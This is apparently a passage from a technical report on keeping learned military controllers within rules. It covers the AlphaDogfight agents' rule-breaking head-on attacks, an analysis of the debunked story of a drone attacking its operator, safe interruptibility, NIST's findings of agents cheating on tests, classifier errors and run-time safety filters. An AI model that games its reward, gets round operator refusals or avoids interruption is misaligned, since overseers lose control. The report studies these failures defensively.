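The penalty still worked fairly well. Pope and colleagues tested 13 versions of the agent in 300 engagements each, and each version lost between zero and seven of them by flying too low. The version they entered in the contest lost none, but two early versions, whose selectors also had an altitude penalty, lost five and seven. A penalty can make breaches rare, but the designer has to test the agent to find out how rare.

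### Limits in place of prices

*Constrained optimisation* lets the designer specify how many breaches are acceptable and leaves the price to the algorithm. The training problem becomes

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ d

where the cost counts breaches and d is a budget, say one breach in 100 engagements. A common method still uses a penalty, written λ, but adjusts it as training goes on. When breaches exceed the budget λ rises, and when they fall below it λ drifts down. In the example above, a λ of 5 leaves the network breaking the rule every time, because 75 − 5 is more than 60. So λ climbs until it passes 15 and breaches stop paying. If someone doubles the value of a win, λ climbs past 30 without anyone having to remember the rule. *Empowering Aerial Maneuver Games Through Model-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies constrained learning to close-range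 air combat, where an agent has to balance aggression against survival.

This is a good way to keep the system from trading violations for reward, but it limits only the average violation. If the average intrusion on the required distance is limited to one foot, the aircraft can still intrude by 100 feet in one engagement out of 100, provided it doesn't intrude in the other 99. A limit on the average is not enough for a rule against hitting the leader, because a single collision endangers the leader's pilot.

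The designer can set the budget to zero, but a finite number of simulated flights can't establish that the breach rate is zero. Even after 3,000 flights without a breach, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence.

That rate also applies only to the simulator and may not hold after a small change. Pope and colleagues found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about a millionth on a different type of graphics processor. The network issued 50 commands a second, so the differences accumulated, and some wins became losses. They dealt with this by cutting off the extra decimal places in training, but a real aircraft differs from its simulation by far more than a millionth.

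### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The 2020 contest is a public example of what happens when a powerful learning method is trained with a score that omits a rule. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, chose eight teams, ranging from a university institute to Lockheed Martin. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and ran the events. The teams started in September 2019, first fought opponents that APL had written, and met for the final in August 2020.

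Each fight was one simulated F-16 against another, with guns only. The simulator did not model bullets. An aircraft did damage for as long as its opponent was within about one degree of its nose and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

(3000 − d) / 2500

which gives 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 and 0 at 3,000. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or it dropped below the minimum altitude, and after 300 seconds the fight was a draw.

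Heron Systems, a small company from the Washington area, won with an agent called Falco. It beat Aurora Flight Sciences 17–2 in the semi-final and Lockheed 16–4 in the final. Falco then beat a human pilot 5–0. The pilot, call sign Banger, was a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course. Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of that course 5–0. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI’s Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*, Falco had trained for about five weeks in billions of dogfights against 102 other agents.

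Falco won with head-on gun attacks that human pilots are not allowed to make in training. The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) describes it turning straight at its opponent, firing, and veering away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. The U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-214* (2022), its manual of air combat training rules, sets a minimum of 500 feet between aircraft in most daytime training. It also requires attackers to break off any gun attack at more than 135 degrees of aspect inside 9,000 feet. Aspect is the angle measured from the opponent's tail, so 180 degrees is nose to nose. That edition came out after the contest, but Aviation Week reported the same 500-foot and 135-degree limits in 2020.

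The simulator did not include either limit, so Falco did not override or bypass a rule in this report's sense. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, told Aviation Week that both Falco's and Banger's aircraft "were violating routinely".

The scoring also rewarded agents for flying close to their opponents. An attacker that closes at a steady speed with its nose on the target does 64 per cent of the damage in a pass at ranges between 1,500 and 500 feet. An agent that broke off at 1,500 feet to leave room for a safe turn would lose that damage. The gun did no damage at ranges under 500 feet, but the scoring did not penalize an agent for being that close.

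The head-on attacks by Lockheed's agent can be traced to its reward formula. One of the agent's three lower networks earned points for getting behind the opponent's tail and lost points for coming too close from there. The other two, the "shooters", had neither term. They were rewarded for pointing at the opponent from any direction, and Pope and colleagues report that they therefore learned to attack from all sides, including head on. In *The intersection between Machine Learning & Guidance, Navigation, and Controls (GNC)*, Aurora's team (Hussain, Gaudio and colleagues, 2021) similarly describes the objective as reducing the enemy's health to zero, and concludes that performance and trust are "hard to balance".

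The 5–0 score overstates what Falco could have done in a real aircraft. Falco received the exact position and motion of both aircraft, which no sensor provides. Banger flew in a virtual-reality headset and brought habits from years of obeying rules that did not apply in the contest. Banger told Aviation Week that the AI could exploit such habits.

Whether anyone should object to Falco's attack depends on the mission. The limits would not apply in real combat, and Banger would "love" an autonomous aircraft to take that shot at a lone enemy. But the distance rule is also useful in war, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly through the wreckage and lose an engine, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Pope and colleagues name only gun damage and low altitude as ways to lose health, so Falco had no chance to learn to avoid debris. An air force might accept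 the risk of hitting debris for a cheap uncrewed jet, but probably not for one flying beside a crewed fighter.

DARPA's next programme, Air Combat Evolution, restored the rules. Johns Hopkins APL implemented training rules and safety protocols for its flights in the framework that runs the agents, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the agents' simulations included the missions' rules of engagement. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced that learned agents had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, against a crewed F-16 in 2023. The agents broke no training rules, according to a statement by the test pilot school's commandant in The Debrief. The commandant also credited the aircraft's safety features with letting the team take more technical risk, so the agents' compliance may not be due to training alone. *Training Environment for High Performance*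 (2025) adds that the aircraft does not integrate real-world sensors or face uncooperative adversaries.

### The drone that attacked its operator only in a story

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone that "killed" its operator in a simulation. As Verdict quoted the talk, the drone had to find surface-to-air missile sites, and the operator decided whether it could attack each one. The operator sometimes refused, but the drone "got its points by killing that threat", so it attacked the operator. According to PolitiFact's account, the trainers then ruled out attacking the operator, and the drone found another way around the refusals.

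None of this happened. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which had organised the conference, published a correction on 2 June. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes the correction, in which Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and said he had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," Hamilton said. An Air Force spokesperson told The War Zone that the service had conducted no such simulation.

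The story is therefore no evidence about how any drone behaves, but one can still examine it as an argument. It needs four premises:

- The reward pays for destroyed sites and pays nothing for obeying a refusal.
- The operator refuses often enough to make a difference to the score.
- The software can take actions that affect whether a refusal counts, and the simulator models their effects.
- Training tries such actions often enough to discover that they raise the score.

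Suppose a destroyed site earns 10 points and the operator refuses 30 per cent of attacks. A drone that always obeys averages 7 points a site, so it could gain up to 3 more per site by stopping refusals from taking effect. Penalising one way of doing this leaves those 3 points available through another, which is why the problem in the story shifts to a different action instead of going away.

A better remedy is to remove the 3 points. If the drone also earns 10 points for standing down when the operator says no, it averages 10 whatever the operator decides, so it gains nothing by changing the decision. The amount has to be right, because at 12 points the drone would score best by proposing targets the operator was sure to refuse.

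A designer could easily satisfy the premises about reward and refusals by accident. The premise about available actions is much harder to meet in a flight controller whose only outputs are turns, climbs and changes of speed, and easier in a system with wide access to other equipment.

### Training for indifference to interruption

Equal reward for standing down is a special case of *safe interruptibility*, which means that an agent neither seeks nor avoids being switched off. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which sets out simple test environments for learning agents, considers an agent that receives no further reward once someone switches it off. Such an agent scores higher by avoiding the switch when its expected future reward is positive, and by seeking the switch when it is negative.

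*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives Orseau and Armstrong's formal definition of safe interruptibility. During training, an interruption has probability θ of replacing the agent's chosen action with another. The trainers keep θ below 1 at first so that the agent can still learn the task, then raise it towards 1 so that the agent eventually always responds to interruptions. The agent is safely interruptible if what it learns under these conditions approaches the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

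Whether they do depends on the learning algorithm. Many algorithms keep a running estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward after taking action a in state s. When the agent moves to a new state s′ and receives reward r, two standard algorithms revise the estimate towards different targets:

Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best action in s′)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the action actually taken in s′)

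Here γ is the discount factor for later rewards. Suppose a wingman is closing on its leader. The best next action is worth 10, but half the time the safety pilot takes over and turns away, which is worth 2. With r = 0 and γ = 1, Q-learning moves its estimate of the approach's value towards 10, as if the pilot never took over. Sarsa moves its estimate towards 6 on average, because it includes the pilot's interventions. Over time, Sarsa therefore learns to favour situations in which the pilot does not intervene.

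Q-learning is *off-policy*, which means it can learn about the best behaviour while something else chooses the actions. It is safely interruptible under certain conditions on exploration. *AI Safety Gridworlds* classifies Sarsa and policy-gradient methods, which are *on-policy*, as not safely interruptible, although a simple modification sometimes makes them so.

This matters for the aircraft and spacecraft in this section. Dunlap and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation, an on-policy policy-gradient method, as did Aurora for its basic dogfighting agent. Dunlap and colleagues chose it because it was widely used and had already worked in space tasks, and interruption was not among their reasons. Lockheed used soft actor-critic, which is off-policy, but the result for Q-learning doesn't automatically extend to it.

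Making a controller indifferent to its stop switch removes its incentive to resist the switch, but does not give it a reason to keep the switch working. The controller will still fly too close to its leader if the reward favours that.

The theory also concerns what an agent learns while people are interrupting it, but engineers often stop the learning before the first flight, as Dunlap and colleagues did. A network trained this way, if nobody interrupted it during training, has had no chance to learn to avoid interruption. It has difficulty instead when the pilot hands back control at a speed and angle that it never met in the simulator.

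### Rule-breaking by current AI agents

AI agents that use language models to carry out tasks on computers also game their specifications. NIST, the US standards agency, searched the records of earlier tests for cheating and found, among other things, agents solving tasks with information the testers had not meant them to have.

Reviewers checked every case of successful cheating that NIST reported, but the agency warns that its search tool may have missed others, so its counts are not absolute rates. The counts are also hard to compare across tests because the models and the number of attempts may differ. NIST also warns that cheating may become a larger threat if more capable models get better at finding new ways to cheat.

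Counts of this kind do not show how often a flight or weapon controller would break a rule. A language-model agent reads its rules as text and can choose among a huge range of actions, while a manoeuvring network receives numbers and outputs a few commands. A run in which an agent cheats on a computer task also cannot be converted into flight hours.

The incentive does carry over, because in both settings training rewards a measured result, and breaking a rule can improve that result. A developer of flight controllers therefore has to measure each controller on its own task, and again after retraining. NIST's findings would bear more directly on a language model that planned a mission and passed instructions to the flight controller, because such a model would also receive its rules as text and have many ways to meet its objective.

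## When the rule is right and the perception is wrong

Suppose a commander orders an armed drone to attack only vehicles that are "confirmed military", and engineers program it to release a weapon only if a trained image classifier has labelled the target a military vehicle. If the classifier gives that label to a farm truck, the drone attacks the truck, and its log shows that it followed the rule. The Patriot crew also followed the rule they were given when programmed criteria mislabelled the Tornado.

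Training the controller better would not help, because it treats the label as correct and would attack the truck even with a perfect reward function.

### Why most of the flags can be wrong

Suppose the drone observes 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military vehicles. The classifier finds 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of everything else:

military vehicles flagged: 0.95 × 100 = 95

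other objects flagged: 0.02 × 9,900 = 198

That makes 293 flags, of which 198, about two in three, are false. All 293 satisfy the rule. The classifier's overall accuracy is still 98%, because it labelled 9,797 of the 10,000 objects correctly.

The flags are mostly false because of the base rate, the share of military vehicles among all the objects the drone sees. If p is the base rate, s the share of military vehicles found and f the share of other objects wrongly flagged, then

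share of flags that are correct = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If half of the 10,000 objects were military, the same classifier would raise 4,750 correct flags and 100 false ones, so only 2% of its flags would be wrong. A developer who tests on such a collection will get a very good result, but it will be a poor guide to how the drone performs over a town. At a base rate of 1%, only about one flag in three is correct, and a commander who writes "confirmed" almost certainly means something stronger than that. For nine flags in ten to be correct at that base rate, the classifier would have to flag only about one in 940 of the non-military objects, instead of one in 50.

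### What a second sensor adds

One remedy is to require a second sensor to confirm each flag. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent of the first's. It then confirms 95% of the 95 true flags and 2% of the 198 false ones, leaving about 90 true flags and 4 false ones. Only about 4% of the remaining flags are wrong, but the pair misses 10 military vehicles instead of 5.

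This result depends on the errors being independent. If the second sensor tends to make the same mistakes as the first, far more false flags survive:

| Chance that the second sensor repeats a false flag | False flags left | True flags left | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 4 | 90 | 4% |
| 10% | 20 | 90 | 18% |
| 50% | 99 | 90 | 52% |
| 100% | 198 | 90 | 69% |

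Two cameras viewing the same truck through the same dust are likely to be near the bottom of the table, and so are two networks trained on the same pictures. A radar and a thermal camera should do better because they fail for different physical reasons. But some errors come from the object itself, and a civilian truck with the same chassis and engine as a military one may fool both.

Different network designs do not guarantee different errors either. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors with quite different architectures on drone images of people. When the light was cut to about a twentieth, all three missed every person in both image collections. These errors were misses rather than false detections, but low light caused them in all three detectors.

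A human who approves each attack is also a second sensor, so the same arithmetic applies. An operator who sees only the drone's picture, with a box around the truck labeled "military", has little independent evidence of what the truck is.

### Recognition in unfamiliar conditions

The 2% in the example is a measurement, and it holds only for conditions like those in which somebody measured it. A difference between the conditions met in use and those seen in training is called distribution shift. For radar images, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists changes of sensor, resolution and viewing angle among the causes, along with the gap between simulated and real data. (SAR is synthetic aperture radar, which produces images of the ground by day or night and in any weather.)

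*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measures how much radar recognition depends on the surroundings. Networks score about 99% on MSTAR, the standard collection of radar images of ten military vehicles. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained and tested a network on the thin frame of ground remaining. The network still identified the correct vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A high score on MSTAR is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned what the vehicles look like.

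Shaya then used a newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, which contains images of 40 models of civilian vehicle. The network trained on images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. It was right on 96.8% of held-out images from those scenes, but on only 22.8% of images from a factory, a city and woodland. Hiding the background in both training and testing raised accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background had contributed to the errors but accounts for only a small part of the loss.

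Viewing angle had a similar effect. With the amount of training data held fixed, average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45.

The most important result for the drone concerns gaps in the training data. Shaya's training set included images of 30 vehicle models at the test angle, but showed the other ten only from an angle 45 degrees away. When tested on those ten, the network identified them correctly 9% of the time and mistook them for one of the other 30 in 89.5% of images. An operator would see an ordinary identification of a known vehicle. Shaya calls such errors confident but reports no confidence scores, so a threshold on the score might still catch some of them. The drone's classifier might also lose less accuracy, because telling military from civilian vehicles is easier than picking one model out of 40.

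Distribution shift can multiply false flags even when the base rate stays the same. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, trained copies of one drone detector on different collections of thermal video and tested every copy on every collection. On test videos from the CST collection, 3% of flags were false when the detector had trained on CST's training videos, and up to 76% were false when it had trained on videos from elsewhere. The detector also mistook aircraft for drones.

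Even the 3% figure makes the detector look better than it would be in use, because the CST collection has more labelled drones than frames, whereas a camera guarding a power station may run for weeks without a drone appearing. The detector that achieved 3% also missed 54% of the drones.

### When an opponent chooses the conditions

Weather and terrain can cause a classifier to make errors, and an opponent will also look for its weak points. Militaries have long used camouflage and decoys, and both work on trained networks.

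In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles of 15 types. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on both identifying the vehicle type correctly and placing a box accurately around the vehicle. The detector scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on real vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral covers. Most of the pictures were close-ups in which the vehicle was plainly visible, so the main difficulty was telling one type from another.

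The researchers recovered part of the loss by using an image generator to add camouflage to the training pictures, which raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9 without lowering it on the others. Simply drawing black bars across the pictures raised it to 62.6. Adding camouflage works best when engineers can anticipate the deception. The generator drew foliage and netting well but could not draw multi-spectral covers convincingly from a text description, and the extra pictures did not help with those covers until the researchers tuned the generator on 14 examples.

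Camouflage can also endanger civilians indirectly. Suppose it cuts the share of military vehicles the drone finds from 95% to 60%. The operators may then lower the score needed for a flag so that the drone finds more. If that raises the false-flag rate from 2% to 5%, the number of objects in the example that are wrongly flagged but satisfy the unchanged rule rises from 198 to 495.

### What a confidence score is worth

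Classifiers usually attach a score to each label, so the commander could demand a score of at least 95%. What that buys depends on how the network computes the score. It produces a raw value z for each class it knows, and then converts the values into shares that add up to 1:

score for class k = e^(z_k) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all known classes j)

Suppose a network can classify objects only as tanks, lorries or cars, and it assigns a combine harvester raw values of 6, 2 and 1 for those classes. The softmax formula takes the exponential of each value and divides it by the sum of all three, so the score for "tank" is 403 / (403 + 7 + 3), or 98%. The formula compares the three classes only with one another, so no part of the score can go to "something else".

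A classifier is *calibrated* if its scores match how often it is right, so that it is correct on 90% of the objects it scores at 90%. Researchers measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bands by score, find the gap between average score and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of predictions. If 600 predictions fall in a band with an average score of 95% and an accuracy of 93%, and the other 400 fall in a band with an average score of 80% and an accuracy of 60%, the error is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2 percentage points.

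A classifier's calibration is measured on average over one mix of objects and may not hold for another. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a collection in which half the objects are military. A score of 95% then means odds of 19:1 that the object is military. Over a town where 1% of objects are military, the prior odds fall from 1:1 to 1:99, and the same score means odds of 19:99, or a probability of about 16%. The classifier is no worse than before, and engineers can correct the score if they know the new base rate, but in war they often won't know it.

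Researchers have worked on keeping confidence scores calibrated when the images change. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) presents a training method that had a lower calibration error than most alternatives on two collections of artificially corrupted photographs, at every level of corruption. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) deals with detectors that locate objects in three dimensions for self-driving cars. Its method accounts for how far the detector's internal representation of an object differs from those of familiar data. It outperformed competing methods both on normal data and under ten kinds of camera and lidar (laser ranging) corruption, each at three severities. These gains are useful, but a lower average error on ten known corruptions does not guarantee a lower error on an eleventh. The operator also cannot use any calibration method to identify which of the objects scored at 90%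 are wrong.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A separate check, called out-of-distribution detection, could raise an alarm when an image looks unlike the training data, and the drone would then treat the target as unconfirmed. One common method compares the network's features, the numbers it computes from each image, with those of every known class, and raises an alarm if they are far from all of them. Another raises an alarm when no label gets a high score.

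Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither method measures unfamiliarity. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The training did not require features that separate cats from dogs, so the dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats'. The distance method achieved an AUROC of 0.537, so it ranked a dog as less familiar than an aeroplane, cat or truck 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

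The score method fails on the combine harvester, which got 98% for "tank". It also raises false alarms on familiar but ambiguous objects, such as a tank half hidden behind a wall. Li and colleagues found that the problem remains with larger models, groups of models and training on examples of odd inputs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise reports that irreducible errors occur particularly among inputs that closely resemble the training data. These inputs are the dangerous ones for the drone, because a classifier is more likely to mistake a civilian lorry for a military one than to mistake a cow for a military lorry.

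Engineers can set an alarm for unfamiliar images so that only, say, 5% of familiar images trigger it, but they can't set the share of unfamiliar images it catches because they don't have those images. The alarms are still useful for detecting large changes, as long as nobody treats the absence of an alarm as confirmation that an image is familiar.

Shaya suggests a cruder check that does not use the network's output. The system compares the angle from which the radar took the image with the angles in its training images of each vehicle. If the gap is large, it passes the image to an analyst. This would catch the angle errors described above, but not errors caused by a new background or a vehicle missing from the training data.

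### Perception Simplex

A stronger kind of check compares the network with a simpler detector whose limits engineers can prove. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) designed such a check for self-driving cars in *Perception Simplex*. Their design adapts the older Simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller backs up a complex one. They reviewed four fatal crashes of cars under automated control and found recurring failures to detect obstacles.

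Their main step was to cut down the task. To avoid hitting something, a car has to know that an obstacle exists and how far away it is, but not what it is. A hand-written lidar algorithm can do that much. It follows the laser returns upwards from the road, and where the slope between neighbouring points changes sharply it marks an obstacle. From the geometry, Bansal and colleagues derived a line of the form

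obstacle height ≥ a × distance + b

above which the algorithm always detects the obstacle, where a and b depend on the lidar and its mounting. If the lidar algorithm finds an obstacle in the car's path that the network has missed, the car brakes.

The guarantee comes with a speed limit, because the car must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. With maximum braking A, worst-case computing delay L and available stopping distance D, the limit is

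v = √((AL)² + 2AD) − AL

In the simulation, A was 7.5 m/s² and L was 0.01 seconds, which gave a speed limit of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h). At that speed the stopping distance was only about 21 metres, although the lidar had a range of 100 metres.

The researchers tested the lidar algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by real cars, with 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision. The automatic comparison passed 7,402. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had found all of them, and that the comparison had failed them mostly because the reference boxes were too large. The result is strong, but they were judging their own algorithm, and many of the 7,565 obstacles are the same vehicle in successive frames. They also deleted obstacles from the network's output in simulation, and below the speed limit the outcomes were the same as if the car had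 braked from the start.

The proof covers obstacles that are above a minimum height and either stationary or moving away. It assumes that nobody is feeding the lidar false returns. The researchers' rule of thumb is that haze cuts the lidar's range tenfold and dense fog cuts it a hundredfold. A range of 10 metres would lower the speed limit to about 12 m/s. At 1 metre there would be no guarantee, because the simulated lidar's lowest beam first meets the road 3.9 metres ahead.

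The larger limitation for the armed drone, which also made the proof possible, is that the lidar algorithm detects obstacles without classifying them. It cannot tell a tank from a farm truck. The approach suits rules about distance, such as the wingman's separation from its leader, although someone would have to extend the proof to moving aircraft. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies the same idea to air taxis that must detect and avoid obstacles as they land. But the "confirmed military" rule depends on the target's class, and there is no comparably simple detector of class to check the network against.

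### Synergistic Simplex

Perception Simplex can only stop the car, and it often stops for obstacles that are not in the way. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduced these needless stops by letting the network and the safety layer exchange information.

When the network misses an obstacle, the safety layer sends it the obstacle and asks for a new plan, then brakes only if that plan is also unsafe. The safety layer also uses the network's estimate of where the lanes are to choose its response. It brakes fully for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only eases off the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores anything further away.

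Safety engineers normally forbid the second exchange because it lets an unproven component influence the proven one. Bansal and colleagues show that the exchange preserves the original guarantee if the borrowed information is independent of obstacle detection, with neither feeding into the other. Borrowing from a stage that feeds the obstacle detector would break the guarantee, because a single fault there could corrupt both the detector and its check.

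The guarantee covers only the case in which obstacle detection fails and lane detection works. If both fail, the chance of an accident is f₁ under Perception Simplex and

f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

under its successor. Here f₁ is the chance that the lane fault causes an accident by itself, f₂ the chance that the missed obstacle does so when nothing stops it, and f₃ the chance that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. With f₁ = 0.5, f₂ = 0.8 and f₃ = 0.5, the risk rises from 50% to 70%. With no safety layer it would be 90%.

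The researchers ran each design ten times in a driving simulator with a parked obstacle that the network had failed to detect. With the obstacle in its own lane, the car hit it in every run with the network alone and stopped in every run with either safety design. With the obstacle beside the lane, the car never crashed, but it finished the route in only one run out of ten with Perception Simplex and seven out of ten with Synergistic Simplex. The researchers tested the request for a new plan separately, in another simulator, where the car got past an obstacle in its lane in 29 of 39 runs. They never combined the two exchanges in one test, and they assumed stationary obstacles and working sensors throughout.

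Lane detection and obstacle detection are independent here only in that neither uses the other's output. Both come from one driving network that works from the same camera and lidar data, so they may well fail together, like the three detectors in the dark. If glare hides both the lane markings and a parked lorry from the network, the lidar algorithm still finds the lorry, but the safety layer may place it in the next lane and only ease off the throttle.

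## Limits placed around a learned controller

Perception Simplex surrounds an image network with a simpler layer whose behaviour engineers can formally verify. Run-time assurance applies the same approach to a learned controller. The controller proposes a command, and a separate mechanism either passes it to the actuators or changes it first. The safety argument depends only on this mechanism, so it holds whatever the controller proposes.

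Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, say a run-time assurance mechanism must first keep the system within its limits, and then stay as close as possible to the proposed command. Since the mechanism doesn't depend on how the controller works, the safety proof gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it after retraining. One of their examples is the Robotarium, a laboratory that lets outsiders upload code to drive a swarm of small robots. The staff could not verify every upload, so a run-time mechanism keeps the robots from colliding.

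Hobbs and colleagues advise leaving the mechanism out if a simple controller can do the job, because the mechanism adds cost, more parts that can fail and another target for a cyberattack. They do not present it as a reason to fly a controller nobody trusts.

When a limit is near, the mechanisms described here, which engineers call safety filters, mostly adjust the controller's command. Some other mechanisms switch to a backup controller instead.

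### Allowed states and safe states

Suppose a wingman must never come within 30 metres of its leader. The allowed states are those that satisfy the rule at this moment:

√((x_L − x_W)² + (y_L − y_W)²) − 30 ≥ 0

where (x_L, y_L) is the leader's position and (x_W, y_W) the wingman's. A wingman 31 metres away satisfies this. If it is closing at 100 metres per second, it will break the rule a hundredth of a second later, and no turn can prevent that.

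The safe set is smaller than the set of allowed states because it contains only those from which the system can be kept within its limits for all future time. A filter has to use the safe set, since one that checked only whether the current state was allowed would intervene too late.

The size of the safe set depends on what the machine can do to recover. Hobbs and colleagues consider a vehicle that moves at constant speed and can recover only by turning steadily to the left. It could be an aircraft near a geofence. If it is heading straight at the fence, it needs one turning radius of room. If it is flying parallel to the fence, it needs no room when the fence is on its right, but two turning radii when the fence is on its left, because the turn first takes it towards the fence. At 200 metres per second, with a sideways acceleration of 30 m/s² (about 3 g), the turning radius is about 1.3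 kilometres, so an aircraft two kilometres from the fence could be safe or unsafe depending on its heading. Adding a right turn to the list of recoveries would enlarge the safe set without any change to the aircraft.

### Braking before an obstacle

The standard example is a vehicle approaching an obstacle. The obstacle is at x = 0 and the vehicle is at a negative x, so a vehicle 8 units away is at x = −8. The vehicle moves towards the obstacle at speed v, and its commanded acceleration u ranges from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full acceleration).

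Full braking from speed v takes a distance of v²/2. The vehicle can stop in time if the distance left, −x, is at least that long. Doubling both sides and rearranging gives the safe set:

h = −2x − v² ≥ 0

At 8 units from the obstacle, h = 16 − v², so the highest safe speed is 4. A vehicle moving at 5 at that point has not touched anything and is still in an allowed state, but it will hit the obstacle at a speed of 3 even with full braking.

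A filter could do nothing until h reached zero and then brake fully. A control barrier function gives a gentler response by limiting how fast h may fall. Position changes at rate v and speed changes at rate u, so

rate of change of h = −2v − 2vu = −2v(1 + u)

The barrier condition requires

−2v(1 + u) + h ≥ 0

This means that h may fall no faster than its own current value. As h shrinks, the permitted rate of fall shrinks with it and reaches zero when h does, so h never becomes negative. Solving for u gives u ≤ h/(2v) − 1. Suppose the learned controller commands full acceleration, u = 1, at a distance of 8:

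| Speed | h | Highest acceleration permitted | Command carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 1 (unchanged) |
| 3 | 7 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 3.5 | 3.75 | −0.46 | −0.46 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 (full braking) |

The filter starts to reduce the command at a speed of about 2.5. At 3 it still allows slight acceleration, and at 3.5 it requires braking at nearly half strength.

Full braking (u = −1) always satisfies the condition inside the safe set, because it makes h's rate of change zero and h is not negative there. The filter therefore always has a command it can issue. If h lacks this property, the filter may reach a state where no permitted command exists.

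### The filter as a minimisation

In general form, the filter solves this problem in every cycle of the control loop:

u_act = the u in U that minimises ‖u − u_des‖²

subject to ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here u_des is the command the learned controller proposes, and u_act is the command the actuators receive. U is the set of commands the machine can carry out, from −1 to 1 in the example. ‖u − u_des‖² is the squared difference between u and u_des, summed over all the controls. The state x now includes everything that describes the vehicle, including its speed. ḣ(x, u) is the rate at which h changes in that state under command u. The function α is zero when h is zero and rises as h rises.

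The example used α(h) = h. With α(h) = 2h, the vehicle could accelerate fully at speed 3, and the filter would intervene later and more sharply. The choice of α determines how soon the filter restricts the controller, but any such α keeps h from going negative as long as the filter can always find a permitted command.

To enforce several rules, the designer adds one condition for each. Dunlap and colleagues gave their inspection spacecraft six: avoid the target, stay within 1,000 metres of it, slow down when approaching it, and keep to 1 m/s along each of three axes. Their collision rule works like the braking example. With a maximum deceleration of 0.078 m/s² and 90 metres of clear space, the spacecraft could approach at up to 3.7 m/s and still stop. The rule about slowing down is far stricter and usually applies first, because it allows only 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s for every metre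 of distance, or 0.41 m/s at 100 metres.

They flew the network and the filter together in a laboratory, using quadcopters that imitated the motion of spacecraft, and report that both coped with real-world disturbances. A motion-capture system tracked the quadcopters, so the flights give little evidence of how the filter would perform with poor position data. They also ran a second filter, based on how quadcopters actually move, to keep the quadcopters away from the walls and one another.

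The limits around a learned controller have to be compatible. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft about to hit the ground and cross a geofence at the same time. If a separate mechanism handles each danger and the more urgent one acts first, the aircraft may avoid the ground by crossing the geofence. A mechanism that considers both limits together can look for a manoeuvre that respects both, but it is slower and more expensive to build.

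### When the model is wrong

The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of the vehicle. If the real brakes deliver a deceleration of 0.8 where the model assumes 1, a vehicle moving at speed 4, 8 units from an obstacle, needs 10 units to stop. The filter computes h = 0 and orders full braking, but the vehicle still hits the obstacle at a speed of about 1.8.

Designers can allow for this by requiring the condition to hold for every disturbance within a stated range. If they assume braking as weak as 0.8, the highest safe speed at 8 units falls from 4 to about 3.6. They can treat sensor error similarly. If the measured distance of 8 could be wrong by 2, the filter should use 6, which lowers the limit to about 3.5 even with full brakes. Each allowance reduces performance, and the guarantee fails if the true error is larger than the stated range.

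Computing the safe set is harder than using it. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, note that the exact numerical method does not scale beyond six continuous quantities. Two aircraft, each with three position and three velocity coordinates, already require twelve, although using relative positions can reduce the number. Engineers can instead derive a smaller safe set by hand, but the filter then intervenes sooner than necessary. They can also simulate a recovery manoeuvre in every cycle and check that it ends somewhere safe. Or they can train a network to approximate the safe set, but the filter then contains a learned component too, so they can no longer rely on it being a simple, checkable mechanism.

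### Shields for discrete choices

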